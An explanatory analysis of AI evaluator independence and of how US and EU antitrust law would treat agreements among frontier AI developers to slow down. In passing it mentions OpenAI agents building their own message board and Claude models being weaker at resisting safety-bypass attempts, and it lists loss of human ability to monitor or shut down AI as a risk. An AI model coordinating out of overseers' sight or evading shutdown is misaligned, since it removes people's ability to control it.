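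An evaluator can also have financial ties to a competitor of the company it evaluates. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't know whether Anthropic still holds the shares or has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the holding but would not forbid the work. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a company whose drug competes with one under discussion may join the debate but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

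Bak-Coleman also distrusts the evaluators' donors. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if oil companies had similar ties to the evaluators of their environmental record. The comparison is a fair test of how these ties look, but he doesn't identify a finding that a donor changed. Donors could also influence findings in either direction. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may prefer a reassuring report, while one who gives out of fear of extinction may prefer an alarming one. METR has many donors, which limits the influence of each, and evaluators could ask large donors to disclose their holdings in AI companies.

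### The researchers' open letter

Some of these problems appear in an open letter that the Forum published on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. The signatories include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan as well as people who run evaluation organisations and would probably gain work from it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five demands:

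1. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
2. Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence after a limited redaction process.
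4. Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering finding.
5. They should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

The ban on other significant business would probably exclude Faculty if it also applied to Accenture. It might also exclude Goodfire, depending on how much of Goodfire's work for OpenAI counts as ordinary business. Apollo's fees would be acceptable because they don't depend on its findings.

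However, the letter lets the company choose its evaluator. A company can still choose well. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of all four organisations that OpenAI picked, though he criticises their terms. But even an evaluator that meets every condition in the letter has a reason to please the company if it hopes to be picked again.

### What would make evaluators more independent

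| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | A company cutting the pay of a critical evaluator | The company's choice of evaluator |
| Assignment by a third party | A company shopping for a lenient evaluator | The company's control over access |
| Rotation | An evaluator growing too close to one company | A wish to please the next company, and the loss of knowledge at each change |
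| Bans on shares and job moves | Personal profit from a favourable report | The interests of donors and owners |
| Licensing | Continued work by evaluators caught misleading the public | The company's choice among licensed evaluators |
| Protection from retaliation | Lawsuits or dismissals that punish criticism | The company's right not to invite an evaluator back |

Gujarat already had auditor rotation and a form of licensing when auditors were falsifying more than a quarter of their readings. Neither measure is likely to be enough for AI while companies choose and pay their evaluators. The combination that worked in Gujarat no longer let plants choose their auditors or set their pay, and it added independent checks.

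For AI, every frontier developer could pay into a fund run by a public body, which would assign the evaluators. The assignments could not be fully random, because a biosecurity specialist can't replace an expert in deceptive models. A company would also need the right to object to an evaluator with ties to a rival. The fund would have to be independent of the companies that pay for it, and METR would have to decide whether money from it counts as company money. A permanent fund could give evaluators the "viable business model" that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC they need (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

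Repeating a fifth of the work would deter AI evaluators much less than it deterred auditors in Gujarat. If an auditor there falsified ten readings, the chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them was about 89 per cent, assuming that they picked each reading separately (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI evaluator may publish only one major report on a company in a year. If another evaluator rechecked one report in five, a softened report would have only a 20 per cent chance of being rechecked. The most important reports would each need a second evaluator with access to the same unredacted evidence.

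Protection from retaliation should also cover a company's employees, whom the Forum's fourth demand doesn't mention. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, even an independent evaluator will learn less from OpenAI's staff.

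Two California bills from 2025 address parts of the problem. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. This is a form of licensing, because the attorney general could revoke a body's designation. But developers could choose their certifier, so certifiers might compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also accept reports of misconduct. That would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't change who hires or pays auditors.

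Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. A regulator can reward accuracy in pollution measurement because two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results. But competent AI evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and it may be years before anyone knows who was right. Paying them for accuracy would be practical only for narrower questions, such as whether a model can complete a given hacking task.

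The law also required the Gujarat plants to admit auditors, and a regulator could shut the plants down. More truthful reports about AI might change little if companies can ignore them. There is also no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as the pollution auditors did, and METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. The greater danger is that evaluators will agree to a narrow investigation, tone down a warning or avoid a question, which would be much harder to detect than a false reading.

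## How competition law judges an agreement to slow down

Even evaluators that every company trusts can check an agreement only if the companies are willing to risk making one. In the US, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all sue over an agreement between rivals, and customers who win collect three times their losses. Felstead points out that a company's lawyers may advise against a joint pause even if it could survive in court, because the case might take years to resolve.

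Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020) discussed this problem in a short section of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, and Hua and Belfield (2021) published the first full analysis in *AI & Antitrust*. They examined 14 kinds of cooperation between AI companies under EU law, from exchanging information to sharing windfall profits, and concluded that careful drafting could avoid serious legal trouble.

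### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if at least two separate companies have agreed on something. A developer that slows down alone doesn't break it, even if it hopes others will follow. Judge Richard Posner wrote in a 2015 opinion, quoted by the law firm Duane Morris, that a firm may raise its price expecting competitors to do the same, provided it hasn't communicated with them about it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint that regional phone companies had conspired to stay out of one another's territories, because the customers who sued had shown little more than that the companies behaved alike.

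Judges can infer an agreement from circumstances, though. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers' Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes a 4 September ruling in a case against 12 makers of containerboard, the material in cardboard boxes. Buyers alleged seven rounds of matching price rises, totalling about 30 per cent. The judge found it plausible that the companies had coordinated six of them and let the case go ahead. The companies had announced the rises publicly shortly before making them. In the first round, they allegedly all raised prices by $50 a ton on the same day, after two and a half years without an increase.

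Two weeks later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September, and so made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

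SpaceXAI tried to leave the case by invoking arbitration, and the subscribers opposed the move (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate it from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision concerned who stays in the case and did not address whether the companies had agreed to anything.

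The subscribers' evidence looks weaker than the box buyers'. The four company heads endorsed different things, and none named a date, a limit or a penalty. Musk expected research to continue at its usual pace. OpenAI and Anthropic did later delay some work, but at different times and for different stated reasons. An agreement would be easier to infer if OpenAI had responded to Anthropic's six-week delay within hours by announcing one of the same length.

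The complaint also cites the employees' letter of July 2026, which is poor evidence for another reason. The employees mainly asked for government support, and US law protects rivals who jointly ask the government to act, even if the action would reduce competition. That protection would not cover a private deal to limit development.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but would presumably need the other developer's consent to assist it. Deciding alone to stop competing would be lawful, but once the other developer consented to the assistance, the two companies might have an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

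It is hard to design a slowdown that is both credible and safe from lawsuits. Felstead notes that the commitments, inspections and penalties that make a promise credible would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement and show its exact terms.

### How a court judges the agreement

If the companies did agree, the court next decides which test to apply. It applies the per se rule to "naked" restraints, which are agreements in which rivals do little except stop competing on price, output or territory. Under this rule, the court does not consider whether the companies had good reasons for agreeing. A joint pause could count as a naked restraint.

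Courts sometimes hesitate to use the per se rule if they have little experience with a type of agreement, or if rivals must cooperate for a product to exist. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered limits that American universities had placed on televised college football. The Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules, but it still struck the limits down.

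AI companies could ask for the same treatment on the ground that no court has experience with agreements to prevent an AI catastrophe. If they got it, the court would normally proceed in three steps:

1. The plaintiffs show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example because customers got better models later.
2. The companies show that it also helped competition, for example by making possible a product that people would otherwise be afraid to buy.
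3. The plaintiffs show that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

If both sides succeed up to that point, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. The second step is the hardest for a slowdown because the court is looking for benefits to competition, while a slowdown's main purpose is to protect everyone from a disaster, including people who never use AI. A slowdown is also meant to slow innovation, and according to a 2026 comment from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, the central question is whether cooperation is likely to hurt consumers, including by suppressing innovation.

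A limit on competition is easier to defend if it is "ancillary", meaning secondary to some wider, lawful cooperation and reasonably necessary to it. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers who wanted to share a building agreed on which goods each would sell there. They did so because Polk would not have joined the project if its neighbour could compete for the customers Polk attracted. A federal appeals court upheld the restriction because it had helped the two shops to open together.

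The AI equivalent might be a joint testing programme in which companies let rivals examine their unreleased models. A promise not to release a model until the tests finish could be ancillary, since the programme would achieve little if companies released models halfway through. Without a joint programme, a promise to slow down cannot be ancillary, because there is no collaboration for it to support.

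### Safety as an excuse, and safety as the victim

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the strongest precedent against an agreement to slow down. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and it refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services.

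Amodei's case for coordination has much the same structure as the engineers'. He thinks competition pushes companies to move faster than is safe, so they need to agree to compete less. His lawyers could reply that the engineers' ban covered every project, however simple, while AI companies could limit their agreement to models that had failed a particular test. They could also reply that an AI catastrophe would harm people who never bought anything from an AI company, but that argument is weaker, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

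*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) is more encouraging, at least for common safety standards. A private association published a fire safety code for electrical equipment that many state and local governments adopted as law. Indian Head, which made plastic pipes for electrical wiring, asked the association to approve them. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipes, and its allies feared the competition. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic pipes, and won 394 to 390.

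Allied Tube argued that it was immune from antitrust law because it had only been trying to influence legislation, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The Court also said that private safety standards can greatly benefit competition if they are based on experts' objective judgment and the procedures stop members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. AI companies could cite the case to defend a testing standard written by independent experts, and critics could cite it against a standard that the leading developers wrote for themselves.

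In two other cases, carmakers limited competition in ways that made the public less safe. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for holding back equipment to reduce smog. The department alleged that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete to develop and install it, and that each had agreed to wait for the others before fitting new devices. The companies settled that October, so no court decided whether the alleged agreement was unlawful. They admitted no wrongdoing but promised not to restrain one another in this way.

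In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the others. According to Clubic, the companies had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Between 2009 and 2014 they coordinated the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. A bigger tank would have let a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The Commission treated this as a cartel although the companies had not fixed prices. It did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a common filler neck for the tanks.

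Supporters of an AI slowdown can fairly say that AI companies would be agreeing to do more for safety, unlike the carmakers, whose agreement ended the competition that was improving their emission controls. An AI slowdown would leave companies free to compete on safety and would limit only how quickly they make models more capable.

The distinction is good but not decisive, because in both cases the authorities objected to rivals limiting technical development, which AI companies would also be doing. The cases also show how an agreement about safety can go wrong. If AI companies agree that 10 tests are enough for release, a company that would otherwise have run 20 has less reason to do so. The companies could reduce this danger by treating any shared standard as a minimum and stating explicitly that every member may do more.

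### From sharing warnings to capping progress

Courts have yet to rule on any of the following agreements between frontier developers, so the table gives likely outcomes under US law.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would make it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Lawful under the rule of reason | Adding prices or release dates |
| Testing each other's models | Lawful under the rule of reason | Learning a rival's plans from an unreleased model |
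| A common test method | Usually lawful under the rule of reason | A test that favours the companies that wrote it |
| A common threshold for release | Uncertain | Companies controlling whether a rival may sell |
| A shared waiting period | Uncertain, with a real risk of per se treatment | A wait longer than any joint safety work needs |
| A cap on the rate of progress | Per se treatment likely | Penalties for moving faster |

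Sharing threat information does not restrict any company's products. If Anthropic finds a way to disable a safeguard that OpenAI also uses, it can warn OpenAI so that both can repair it. A legal analysis on Mondaq groups such warnings with incident reports and defensive techniques, and contrasts them with discussions of capabilities, training investment or release dates. OpenAI could therefore safely tell its rivals how its agents built their message board in July, but it would take a greater risk by telling them privately how long it planned to delay Astra as a result.

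OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, and each learned something useful about its own without having to delay anything. In August 2025 they published the results of running their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with something harmful. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but were worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training.

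The exercise left out GPT-5, which OpenAI released that same month. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have tested only public models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. Testing unreleased models would do more for safety, because the developer could fix problems before release. But the testers would also learn how capable their rival's next product was and roughly when to expect it. An outside evaluator could run the tests instead and pass on only the safety findings.

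A shared test method goes a little further, since companies have to agree on one way to measure danger, but each company can still decide what to do about the result. The main risk, as in *Allied Tube*, is that companies will choose a method that favors their own products. For example, if the industry adopted perplexity as its shared measure of capability, a rival might complain that OpenAI had proposed it because its own models did well on it.

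Companies that adopt a common threshold for release also agree to act on the result. According to Clubic, Zuckerberg distinguishes between giving up on making better cars and refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. A threshold can be a safety standard like the second, but it can also keep a competitor's product off the market. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, an unsigned newsletter article, warns that a company that helps set the threshold can influence whether its rival's model passes. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would give companies a respectable argument for being judged under the rule of reason.

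The legal risk also depends on how the companies enforce the threshold. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners alleged that a trade association had refused to approve its product and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed without requiring the maker to show wider harm to the public. AI developers would face a similar complaint if they persuaded cloud companies not to rent chips to anyone whose model had failed their test. Publishing the result and letting customers decide would carry much less legal risk.

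A shared waiting period of, say, 60 days slows research directly. Companies could defend it best by showing what they need the time for. Suppose each company must let the others examine its new model during the wait, and the examination takes 20 days. A 20-day wait might be ancillary to the joint examination, but the companies would struggle to justify the other 40 days that way. They would have to argue that slower progress is good in itself, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Professional Engineers*.

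A cap on the rate of progress is the hardest kind of agreement to defend. If companies agree that none of them will increase the computing power of its largest training run by more than, say, half each year, the agreement is very close to a production quota. The cap would apply however safe a company's models were, so the companies could not argue that it delayed only dangerous products. It would also help the leader stay ahead, because a company that was behind could not catch up by investing more.

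The agreements that would slow AI the most are therefore the most likely to be unlawful. Antitrust law gives companies good reason to hesitate over a joint cap on AI development, but it is a weak excuse for not sharing warnings or testing one another's models.

### Why the lawyers disagree

Experienced antitrust lawyers reached different conclusions about the September proposals, partly because they had different agreements in mind. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that AI companies don't need to coordinate to sell safe products, and that they need no exemption for legitimate work on safety and security because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. It also quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, as saying that existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products".

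Kanter is probably right about the first few rows of the table. But his claim that companies don't need to coordinate fits ordinary product safety better than a race, where a company that slows down alone may let a careless rival take the lead. The laws Khan cites would apply to that rival, but many of them work mainly by punishing companies after someone has been harmed.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, takes nearly the opposite view. According to Clubic, he argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and helps competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects it. This is a clever answer to *Professional Engineers* because he claims that customers will get more AI in the long run if the industry avoids a disaster, not that competition is too dangerous for AI.

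A court would need evidence for that forecast. Suppose a slowdown harms customers as much as losing six weeks of AI services would, and a catastrophe would shut the industry down for ten years. The slowdown increases expected output only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1.2 percentage points. The companies would have to persuade a judge that their agreement achieved this, although experts' estimates of the total risk range from almost nothing to near certainty. Lawrence's appeal to ancillary restraints also works only if the slowdown serves some wider cooperation.

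John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies hurt their own legal position by talking about slowing down. He says antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only then at its purpose. It would have been wiser for the companies to talk about developing safety protocols together and treat slower releases as a consequence, but new wording alone won't protect them. If the protocols are an excuse for a delay the companies had already chosen, a court can disregard them.

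Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and formerly second in command of the antitrust division, warns of a different danger. Companies that agree not to deploy safety measures could be accused of "quality fixing", in which rivals agree not to improve their products. The European carmakers did something similar. His warning applies even to companies that mean well, because a common standard can easily become the most that any of them does.

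Felstead takes a position between Lawrence and the sceptics. He thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside the market, but he wouldn't count on it, and companies shouldn't either. A pause with a clear trigger, an independent assessor and a fixed end is much easier to defend than a general promise to slow down, but *Professional Engineers* would still be a serious obstacle.

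### What the research and production statute covers

Congress has already made some cooperation between rivals less risky. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying joint venture. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of triple that amount. A company that wins may also be able to recover its legal fees.

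If ten million subscribers each paid $240 a year, and a court found that an unlawful agreement had made their service 5 per cent less valuable, their losses would be $120 million. The companies would normally owe three times that, $360 million, but under the Act they would owe $120 million.

The Act's definition of a joint venture covers experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. According to Felstead, jointly designing attacks on models or sharing technical measures of how reliable the models are would probably qualify. However, the guarantee protects only companies making or carrying out a contract, so it might not cover an informal understanding between researchers.

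The Act doesn't cover most of what a slowdown would involve. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, agreements to divide a market, and most restrictions on members' research outside the venture. A shared waiting period would restrict that outside research. Exclusion doesn't make an agreement unlawful, but it leaves the companies subject to the ordinary rules, including triple damages for violations.

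In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop standards. They qualify only if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals, roughly the safeguards missing in *Allied Tube*. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. A body that wrote a common test for AI models could therefore be protected while Anthropic and OpenAI, if they sat on its committees, were not.

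### How EU law treats the same agreement

An agreement between American companies can break EU law if it affects customers in Europe. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that limit production, investment or "technical development", so a cap on AI progress fits the text even more closely than it fits Section 1. If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, the Commission doesn't have to prove that it had any effect, and the Commission took this approach with the carmakers.

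Unlike the American per se rule, though, this is not necessarily the end of the matter. Under Article 101(3), any agreement can be lawful if the companies prove four things:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that isn't indispensable.
- It doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

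Companies could make a reasonable case for a common release threshold. They could argue that it leads to safer technology, that users benefit along with everyone else, and that the agreement is indispensable because they face a prisoner's dilemma in which no company would accept the delay alone. A cap on progress signed by every frontier developer would have trouble meeting the last condition, on preserving competition, because customers could not turn to a faster rival.

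EU judges have also sometimes accepted limits on competition that serve a public aim. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar prohibit lawyers from partnering with accountants, because the rule protected lawyers' independence. In 2023, the court clarified that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A testing standard that happened to delay some releases might be allowed under *Wouters*, but a cap on progress almost certainly would not.

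The EU has a separate exemption for joint research, based on the idea that companies with complementary skills make more progress together. But it doesn't cover agreements in which competitors limit their output or sales, so it has much the same gap as the American statute.

Hua and Belfield note that the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and that private claims can be far larger than the fine. They cite a British claim against Mastercard that sought £14 billion for 46 million consumers after a Commission decision that imposed no fine. The parties later settled for £200 million. An American waiver would not bind the Commission or European courts, so companies that sell AI in Europe would need a slowdown to be lawful there too.

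## Guidance, exemption or legislation

Companies that want to slow AI development together could get legal protection in several ways. The US antitrust agencies could publish guidance or review a particular plan, and Congress could exempt some agreements from antitrust law. A law that required every developer to slow down would make an agreement unnecessary.

### What each kind of relief protects against

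| Relief | Federal enforcers | State attorneys general | Private suits | Time needed | How companies or officials could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Makes a suit unlikely | May influence a court | May influence a court | Months | Companies stretch vague wording |
| Business review letter | Makes a Justice Department suit unlikely | Little protection | Little protection | Usually months | Companies do more than they described |
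| Agency safe harbour | Strong protection within its conditions | Little protection | Little protection | Months | Companies meet the conditions only on paper |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A legal defence | A legal defence | A legal defence | Months | Officials favour the companies they invite |
| Statutory exemption | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Often years | Companies pass off a cartel as safety work |
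| Legal duty to slow down | No agreement to attack | No agreement to attack | No agreement to attack | Often years | Big companies lobby for rules that small ones can't afford |

An agency issues guidance to tell companies how it reads the law and when it is likely to sue. Guidance limits only the agency's own choices, as Mondaq explains, although a court may give it some weight when a state or a customer sues. The four subscribers who sued over the alleged slowdown in September could still have sued if both federal agencies had approved it beforehand.

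To get a business review letter, a company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department can change its mind later. A review usually takes months, but officials can speed it up. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days. A similar promise for AI would have helped OpenAI in August 2026, when it was deciding how to restrict Astra and could not wait months to learn what it was allowed to discuss with its rivals.

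A safe harbour is a set of published conditions under which companies are protected. The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors contained one for joint research. The agencies would not normally challenge a research venture if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. The safe harbour excluded agreements that are unlawful per se, so it probably wouldn't have protected a joint cap on AI progress.

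The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department was considering new guidance in the autumn of 2026, and neither agency appears to have issued any by the start of December. Companies discussing a joint pause today therefore have less official advice than in 2023, when GovAI's researchers proposed such a pause.

### Precedents from cybersecurity and defence

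In April 2014 the two agencies issued a policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. They considered such sharing unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies exchanged technical details, such as attack signatures, and did not share prices, output or strategic plans.

Congress went further the next year with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share threat information or help one another against attacks. The exemption does not permit price fixing, boycotts or exchanges of plans for future competition. Supporters of an AI exemption can cite the Act as evidence that Congress thought guidance was not enough. But neither the statement nor the Act covers an agreement to delay product releases, and that kind of agreement is what makes a slowdown legally risky.

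The Act was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress has extended it to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has voted to extend it to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. ArcaMax reports that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal.

The Defense Production Act offers a stronger precedent for joint action. Under section 708, the government can invite rivals to make a voluntary agreement that serves the national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. An official sponsors the agreement, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims.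 Most of the Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, but section 708 is permanent.

In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. The agreement took effect about three months after a public meeting to draft it. That is much faster than Congress usually acts, and the government could try the same procedure for AI without a new law. However, officials have mainly used section 708 to increase the supply of things such as masks or tanker space. An agreement to slow AI development would do the opposite, and a court might doubt that the Act allows it.

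None of this would bind European authorities. The European Commission can give informal advice, so Constantin (2026) is slightly too pessimistic in writing, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver. In April 2020, the Commission sent drug makers a letter supporting their cooperation to prevent shortages of hospital medicines. But such a letter protects companies much less than a statute would.

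### Who wants an exemption

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", The Indian Express reports. But on its own, an agency can only explain how it interprets the law or promise not to sue. A real waiver would need new legislation from Congress or an existing statute such as the Defense Production Act.

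OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that the three needed no waiver to talk about it. He is probably right about conversations that resemble sharing information about cyber threats. But on 7 October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

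Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on 15 September that, in his personal view, "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulation can keep new competitors out, and an exemption can let existing ones stop competing with each other. His objection is stronger against an exemption that lets the leading companies write rules for everyone else than against one that lets them warn each other about a dangerous flaw, because such warnings would keep nobody out.

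Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and he promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. A company could use that meeting to ask for a business review letter, though the letter wouldn't stop the subscribers' lawsuit.

PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the industry's largest companies. Supporters reply that legal uncertainty does harm too. An article on Just Security argues that antitrust questions depend so much on the facts of each case that company lawyers can't simply let researchers call their counterparts at a rival. A researcher who has found a flaw in several companies' models may be too busy for a long legal review, and the warning may then come too late.

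That is a good argument for protecting warnings but a much weaker one for an antitrust exemption for joint delays, because companies rarely need to agree on a 90-day wait within a few hours.

### What the Schiff and Banks bill covers

A bill with an antitrust exemption was already before Congress when Amodei asked for one. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The announcement from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), focuses on stopping foreign developers from distilling American models, but the bill covers much more than that.

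It contains two exemptions. One would let companies share information and assistance about AI security risks. The other would let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

Both apply to six kinds of risk:

- theft or harmful use of AI by certain foreign states, such as China
- substantial help with biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapons
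- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to monitor or shut down an AI system
- autonomous self-improvement that could lead to any of these harms
- unauthorised access to a model, if it could lead to one of these harms or benefits such a foreign state.

Companies could therefore use the bill to agree to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build its successor. They might even use it to defend a cap on training. Either agreement would go far beyond the "safety conversations" in Amodei's essay.

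The exemption would offer less certainty in court than it appears to, because the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving another purpose. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agree to a three-month delay, and an executive writes an email welcoming the extra time to sell the current models. A customer's lawyers would present the email as evidence of a second purpose. The companies might still win, but only after handing over internal documents and perhaps going through a trial.

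Protection against state law is also unclear. The bill borrows a definition from the 2015 cybersecurity Act that covers state antitrust laws if they are consistent with federal ones. It then adds that the laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict", but this does little to clarify which state laws the definition covers.

The bill leaves larger gaps in its protections for the public. Companies must notify the Justice Department, but they don't have to wait for an answer. The notice stays secret, the department may use it only to seek an injunction, and the FTC doesn't receive it. The bill doesn't require officials to attend the companies' meetings, gives other developers no right to join an agreement, and has no expiry date.

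Its ban on price fixing, market division and boycotts applies expressly only to the exemption for sharing information. Companies that fixed prices under cover of a joint delay would probably fail the "exclusive purpose" test anyway. But if companies refused to supply a rival whose model had failed a safety test, the case would be harder to judge, since they might sincerely regard the boycott as a safety measure.

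An earlier version kept more power for the agencies. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, offered it in June as an amendment to the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). It required notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC, and companies would lose the exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, harm to competition would no longer be enough for the attorney general to stop companies that have proved their purpose. The attorney general would have to show a court that their agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall.

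The July bill has supporters in both parties and 14 endorsers, including the Future of Life Institute and Google, the only frontier developer among them. The bill is a statutory exemption, though Banks calls it a "safe harbor", according to Capitol Releases. It would therefore protect companies from private suits as well as agency enforcement.

### The exemption and the defence bill

The bill's sponsors also tried a faster route, through the defence bill that Congress passes nearly every year. A provision attached to that bill can become law without a separate vote. GovInfo's Congressional Record shows that Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment to the Senate's version. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year.

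But a Senate vote to begin debating the bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI. MeriTalk reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the overall level of funding.

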